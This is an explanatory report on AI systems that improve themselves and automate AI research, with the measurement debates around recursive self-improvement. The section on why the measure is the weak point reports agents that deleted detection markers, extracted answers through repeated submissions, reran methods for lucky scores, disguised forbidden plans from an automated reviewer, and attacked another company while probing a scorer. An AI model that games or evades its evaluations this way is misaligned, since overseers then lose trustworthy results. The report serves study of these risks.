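STaR, from 2022, automated little more than the third job. As Liu and van der Schaar describe it, the model starts with a few worked examples and a much larger set of problems that have answers but no written reasoning. The model attempts the problems, and a program fine-tunes it on the attempts that reached the right answer. The program can also give the model the correct answer as a hint and prompt it for reasoning that leads there. People supplied the problems, the answers and the order of training. The test checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer becomes training data, and a hint makes that more likely.

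Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023, chooses its own training tasks by tracking what it can already do and judging which new tasks are within reach. It stores each new skill as a reusable Python function, so a function for making planks could become one step in a function for making a table. Voyager did better than versions that chose tasks by rules set by people, including a curriculum designed by an expert. Minecraft suits this approach because it offers a huge number of possible tasks, and it is easy to check whether the agent has made a table. SEAL, which wrote its own training examples, still needed people to supply passages and questions with known answers.

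### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

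1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

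The loop ran for 80 rounds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made the changes. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The model's weights never changed. The gains came from better tools, such as an editor that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and from better routines. In one routine, the agent attempts a task several times and a model picks the best attempt. This uses more computation per task, so plain retries might have produced some of the gain. Picking the best of many agents also inflates the winner's score. The winning agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, over seven percentage points more than on the full benchmark.

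Both the self-modification and the archive mattered. Progress tapered off after the early rounds when the researchers had the original agent make every change. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder to find. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

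The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This makes sense because an agent that scores well won't necessarily produce better agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the most ambitious successor, tackles the seventh job. People wrote the procedure that turns the logs into an instruction for the next change, and the agents can't edit it. The design also relies on the test and the self-modification both being programming tasks, so getting better at the test, unlike getting better at writing poetry, also makes an agent better at changing itself.

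In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. They tested this system, DGM-Hyperagents, on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot practised walking forward during the search, but the final test was to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores over five runs.

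| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. One later version accepted 94% of papers and was correct on 52% of them, so a system can score about half by accepting nearly everything. A reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.630, which is a better baseline than zero for the 0.710. Without people adapting it to each task, DGM-Hyperagents did about as well as the version they had adapted, though not significantly better.

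The system also began to keep records without being programmed to. It wrote code to track scores across versions and stored notes on why the scores had changed. In one note, it recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was more balanced. When a later version accepted almost everything, the system identified this as an overcorrection and wrote stricter criteria for rejection. Hu had found no reliable benefit from giving a playbook-writing process its own memory, so these records and revisions are some of the best evidence that an agent can usefully revise how it learns.

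### A search that speeds up its own training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) works on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Two Gemini models propose changes to a computer program. The smaller, faster model supplies many ideas, and the larger one more considered suggestions. Automated evaluators run and score each new program. A database stores the results and selects earlier programs to include in later prompts.

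The developers tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

One of AlphaEvolve's results sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. AlphaEvolve made a kernel, a small program that performs a heavy calculation on a chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. Ten savings of 1% would shorten training by just under 10%. Such savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they make the next model cheaper to train and don't by themselves make it better at finding further savings.

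Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, work that had previously taken people months.

People still have to say what counts as better. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator, and also describes the problem and writes a simple starting program. Even the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months refining their goals, because constraints they hadn't thought to specify became apparent only when they saw AlphaEvolve's results.

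### Agents that design their own experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents took over much more of the research. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of a problem that people would face if they had to supervise models more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

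gap recovered = (strong model trained by the method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

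Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and post its findings on a forum that the others read. One simple method trained the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them, and recovered 68% of the gap. Another method estimated when the weak model's labels were likely to be wrong and corrected them, which recovered 78%.

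People still chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Even then, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports, they recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. More detailed guidance did harm, because when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first running small tests of their assumptions.

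The 23% and 97% figures do not compare people and agents fairly, because the agents put in far more hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test set. Results on other data are more informative. With some adjustment of its settings, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on judging mathematics answers and 47% on judging code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

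The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. This fits their view that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. But it isn't strong evidence that such methods fail at scale, because the researchers tried only one idea and suspect they drew too weak a signal from the larger model.

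### Ten alignment failures and a stronger model

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar approach to alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. They chose ten failures that already had benchmarks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

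The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, each measured as a share of the distance to a perfect result. A method that closed 40% of the distance on each of three benchmarks would score 40%, while one that closed 90%, 30% and 0% would score zero, despite having the same ordinary average. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

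The top method for every failure also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of generalisation than the weak-to-strong project produced. The variety of benchmarks seems to be one reason, since the resulting method did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark.

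The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could improve their ideas through repeated tests. They add that the agents' score is biased upwards, since it was the best of roughly 150 noisy results. In a fairer test of human judgement, the researchers gave some agents a person's idea as a starting point. Across 30 runs with such ideas and 30 without, the agents did about equally well.

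In the most direct case of AI helping to train its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours Sonnet was trying to fix, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet could choose the examples but not the training method. The audit covered only those ten behaviours, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others.

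### Who did each job

In this table, "people" includes any rule people fixed in advance, and "shared" means the system made real choices within limits people set.

| System | Goal | Tasks or experiments | Change | Test | Diagnosis | Storage | Procedure and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | people | people | AI | people | nobody | people | people |
| Voyager (2023) | people | AI | AI | shared | AI | people | people |
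| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | people | people | AI | people | shared | people | mostly people |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | people | people | AI | people | shared | people | people |
| DGM-Hyperagents (2026) | people | people | AI | people | AI | shared | shared |
| Weak-to-strong agents (2026) | people | AI | AI | people | AI | shared | shared |
| Agents for ten alignment failures (2026) | people | AI | AI | people | AI | shared | mostly people |

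AI has taken over more of the work between setting the goal and judging the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reviews the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played in the weak-to-strong project. This understates the work of building the test, because the researchers put a lot of effort into removing clues that would let agents score well without solving the problem. For example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't guess whether a program was right from how hard the task looked.

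The agents seem to have benefited from what others had already learned. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read one another's results, the improvement on one failure fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial survey of earlier research reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. These are single runs, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

### Why the measure is the weak point

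A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that score well. If a change can raise the score without serving the goal, enough rounds of search will probably find it, and later changes will build on it. An error in the measure can therefore direct the whole search towards the wrong goal, while an error in another part of the loop usually wastes an attempt.

The crudest way to cheat on a measure is to change the measure itself. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program used to identify these false claims.

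Keeping the scoring program on a separate server prevents that, but the scores can still reveal the answers. In the weak-to-strong project, agents submitted a set of predictions, changed the label on one example and submitted again. The change in score showed which label was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still found ways to cheat.

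Other tricks exploited the tasks. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which defeated the aim of learning how to train a model when nobody can check the answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them. They recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

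Random variation can also raise a score. If repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will score about three points above the average, even though the method has not improved. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer or wrote training data that imitated a benchmark.

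None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. The set-up made cheating harder because agents never saw the test examples and a separate copy of Claude had to approve their code before it ran. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught, and the monitor that confirmed those cases used the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

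Agents may look for information about how they are scored even when nobody asks them to. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The obvious protection is to keep the measure out of the system's reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this with DGM-Hyperagents, partly for safety, and acknowledge that it limits how far the system can modify itself. But a fixed measure eventually stops being useful. Once agents solve nearly all of a benchmark, it can't be used to measure further improvement, and a sufficiently capable agent may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Somebody then has to write a new test. If the system writes it, it can make the test easier to pass. An independent AI could write the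 test instead, but people would still need a way to establish that this second system was reliable and didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Gains over many rounds and on new tasks

Loops with an outside test have kept improving for longer than loops in which a model judges itself. The self-training experiments by Song and colleagues ran out of useful signal within two or three rounds, while the Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents after round 56. It is unknown whether it would have kept improving past round 80. Its underlying model was frozen, so better tools could only help the model use its existing abilities more fully.

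DGM-Hyperagents ran for longer and shows clearer signs of levelling off. The researchers took systems that had learned on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. With the meta agent held fixed, these systems reached a median score of 0.630 after 50 rounds. In a separate experiment, where the meta agent could keep changing itself, they reached 0.640 after 200 rounds, while systems that started from scratch reached 0.610. That difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience therefore sped up progress, but there is little sign that it raised the eventual limit or that improvement was accelerating.

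The faster progress came from a better way of improving. Transferring only the meta agent raised the score by 0.620 in 50 rounds. Transferring only the task agent raised it by 0.100, and the original meta agent produced no median gain. Part of the difference again came from formatting, because every system started at zero by giving answers that the grader couldn't read. But the transferred meta agents solved that problem and went on to do useful grading on a task they had never seen. Starting from a grading program that people had written, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

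The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve one, so the harder benchmark may have produced more broadly useful tools. The evolved code also improved results with a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks with the evolved code, compared with 19.0% with the original agent's code.

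The speed of future gains will depend heavily on how long each test takes. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour can try 48 a day on one chip. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for two days, the same chip can test about 180 ideas a year. Chen and colleagues expect longer tests to slow automated alignment work as the remaining failures become rarer and take longer to observe. They worry that capabilities will improve faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

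## How well AI does real research work, and what people still decide

Anthropic's agents beat human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision using a score that people had built for them. Ordinary research at an AI company rarely has such a score. A researcher has to decide which problem is worth a week of work, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and work out whether a small gain is real. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of this work AI does, and METR examined some of Anthropic's internal data.

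### Success rates on delegated tasks

OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a sequel with the same title in November. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

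Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The September figures count success differently. They include tasks in which a person helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the sessions it couldn't classify. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

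OpenAI also sorted the text that agents produced by the type of work it served, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. That share is a poor measure of how much planning the agents influence, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Still, it is consistent with OpenAI's description, in which people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

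In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. For GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

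Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, weighted by how long the work would take a person. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure. In one case that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

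### How the choice of tasks changes the result

A success rate on delegated work depends on what people choose to delegate. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% could come from better models, better choices or both. In this invented example, researchers delegate a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks:

| | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Familiar tasks, share of all | Overall success |
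|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 10% | 26% | 23% |
| October, same model, easier choices | 60% | 10% | 72% | 46% |
| October, better model, slightly easier choices | 80% | 30% | 32% | 46% |

In the second row, researchers have learned what the model is good at, but the model itself hasn't improved. Conversely, people who trust a better model may give it harder work, and the overall rate then understates its improvement. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes only part of the problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI found that monitoring training runs, which agents now do well, was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. Some of the doubling may therefore come from the changing mix of tasks, but the published figures don't show how much.

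Participants' choice of tasks can distort even a randomised experiment. In experiments on AI and programming speed, METR had developers submit tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. In a February update, METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." When developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment underestimates AI's benefit.

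Giving everyone the same task avoids both problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success. It compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

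Faster work also isn't always more valuable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save the company four years of labour.

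### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on individual tasks matters for recursive self-improvement only if it makes the models improve faster. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic. A small team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

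METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that recent improvement on well-specified tasks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence it makes public comes mainly from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic was partly catching up, since a company can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use.

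Newer unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support that account. Mowshowitz gives METR's overall judgement as about a doubling, with a wider interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed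 without Claude.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR had unusually broad access, but it couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

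Whether AI has doubled the pace of research or fallen slightly short matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

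All these estimates concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability had accelerated from about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, gives an example of the difference. Open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes they reviewed, even though the fixes had passed the SWE-bench tests.

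Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as models improve. According to Anthropic, METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks that take people at least 16 hours, because METR's test tasks could not measure much beyond that.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

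If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) calculates this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each contributes 5 of the 10 points that an index gains in a year. If computing power keeps contributing 5, software has to contribute 15 to bring the total to 20, so software progress must triple. Cotra puts the range at two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
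2. Software progress takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives them equal weight, the rate of progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the total is ten times.

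Ten times the labour here means each researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some tasks can't be divided.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour had two-thirds of the weight in the second step instead of half, software progress of two to three times would require only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour. If overall progress had sped up by 1.4 times, as in METR's comparison that included other developers, software would have to contribute 9 points instead of 5. That is 1.8 times as much, which would take about 3.2 times the labour with equal weights.

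Reports from Anthropic's staff are closer to the high figure. In March 2026, the median employee in a survey of 130 estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Cotra cites more recent informal reports of about 12 times. Such comparisons are difficult because people have to imagine doing the same work without tools they now use all day. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

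Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tests the March claim with a thought experiment. If the claim were true, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having its technical staff work without AI but do four hours of work, including meetings, in every hour. Redwood Research considers an effect that large very unlikely.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding has a one-third weight in research output, eight times as much code doubles that output (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR disagree with the argument, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic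 says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### A test of research judgement

Few experiments have tested whether models can make the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic still leave to people. In one, Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice of direction led the session astray. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which also had the record of how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

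Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. Anthropic says the comparison between model and person isn't like-for-like, because it deliberately chose moments when the person had room to improve. Suppose a person and a model each choose a good next step 80% of the time, independently. If researchers look only at moments when the person chose badly, the model will still choose well 80% of the time and look far better. So a model could win at 64% of such moments and still have worse judgement than a person overall.

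The rise from 51% to 64%, or about 17 more wins in 129 cases, is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. However, the judge was a Claude model assessing other Claude models' suggestions, and it might prefer ideas that resemble its own.

The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen. Anthropic still considers people better at picking important problems, judging whether a result can be trusted and recognising when to abandon an approach.

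### Whether fast experiments can replace judgement

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not slow AI progress much. Major new ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude has become very good at this kind of work. In one standard test, it has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

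Anthropic also makes a more cautious argument, which assumes that Claude never develops good research taste. If setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and AI does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work than before. For example, if direction-setting takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else instant, output could rise to at most 20 times its current level (1/0.05). If people must also check the results, and that takes another 15% of their time, the limit falls to five times.

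Checking AI's work may well take a lot of time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Automated review helps, but Anthropic found in a test on past changes that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. OpenAI had a similar problem after it released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. The next day, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

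The more an experiment costs, the less a model can make up for poor judgement by running many of them. Suppose one in ten of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of a model's. If tests are almost free, the model can try 50 ideas while the expert tries ten, and each will average one success. But some ideas need a large training run to test, and a company that can afford only ten such runs would expect one success from the expert's ideas and 0.2 from the model's.

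Quick tests also have to be accurate. Among 1,000 of the model's ideas, 20 would work and 980 wouldn't. If 5% of the bad ideas look good by luck, the search produces 49 false successes alongside the 20 real ones. Repeating the tests would remove most of the false ones, unless the test itself rewards the wrong thing. A person still has to recognise when a result is too good to be true or doesn't matter.

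Sceptics argue that the tasks people still do are the ones most likely to limit progress. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its September report, saying that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear. OpenAI's researchers have complained about the agents' judgement, which suggests that judgement could be one of these tasks.

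METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but other researchers can't assess METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. The finding also doesn't settle the dispute, because people were choosing the research directions during the acceleration METR measured. Cheap experiments clearly made those people more productive, but that doesn't show the same experiments would be as useful under an AI's direction. Anthropic's open-ended safety project provides only limited evidence on this, since its agents made much less progress without starting directions from people.

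Anthropic replies that judgement could improve as other abilities have. Models once failed to explain jokes and later learned to. The rise from 51% to 64% fits this view, though it comes from one small test with a Claude model as the judge.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Recursive self-improvement can keep accelerating without ever more outside resources only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. A one-off doubling in the pace of progress is therefore not enough. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of this feedback and whether it could be strong enough to sustain itself.

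Cotra's square-root formula gives a simple version. Suppose AI does the research, and consider the time it takes to double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same computing power achieves twice as much. Let m be the factor by which each doubling multiplies the useful labour of AI researchers, c the factor by which experiment compute grows in the meantime, and d the factor by which the next doubling requires more research. Then:

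time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / √(m × c)

The doublings get shorter if √(m × c) is greater than d. If experiment compute doesn't grow, √m must be greater than d. A doubling in efficiency lets a company run twice as many agents on the same chips, so m might be about 2. It could be higher if the agents also become more capable, or lower if extra agents duplicate one another's work.

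In this invented example, the first doubling takes 12 months and each one requires 1.5 times as much research as the last:

| AI labour after each doubling | Experiment compute | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | constant | 9.0 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times as much | constant | 12.7 months | 13.5 months | 14.3 months |
| 2 times as much | grows 50% a year | 10.4 months | 9.2 months | 8.4 months |

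In the first row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating until the software reaches some limit that the formula omits. In the second row, progress slows even though AI does all the research, because the work gets harder faster than the agents get better. Full automation is therefore not enough for runaway improvement.

The third row also shows acceleration, but it depends on new chips. As doublings get shorter, less new computing power arrives during each one, so the pace eventually settles at about one doubling every three and a half months. Progress would then be very fast but would stop accelerating unless the supply of chips also grew faster.

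Better AI could help pay for those chips by bringing in more revenue, although new factories and power stations take years to build. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, but lists chip production, electricity and the possibility that research judgement doesn't improve with scale among the possible reasons it might.

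Researchers don't yet know the values of m and d well enough to tell which row is most realistic. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence if the acceleration compounds. Both extrapolations require the gains from AI labour to keep exceeding the growing difficulty of the work. A year of faster progress is consistent with either that or a single large gain from automating the easier parts of research. The next few doublings would help to distinguish the two, particularly if each took less time than the last while experiment compute grew no faster than before.
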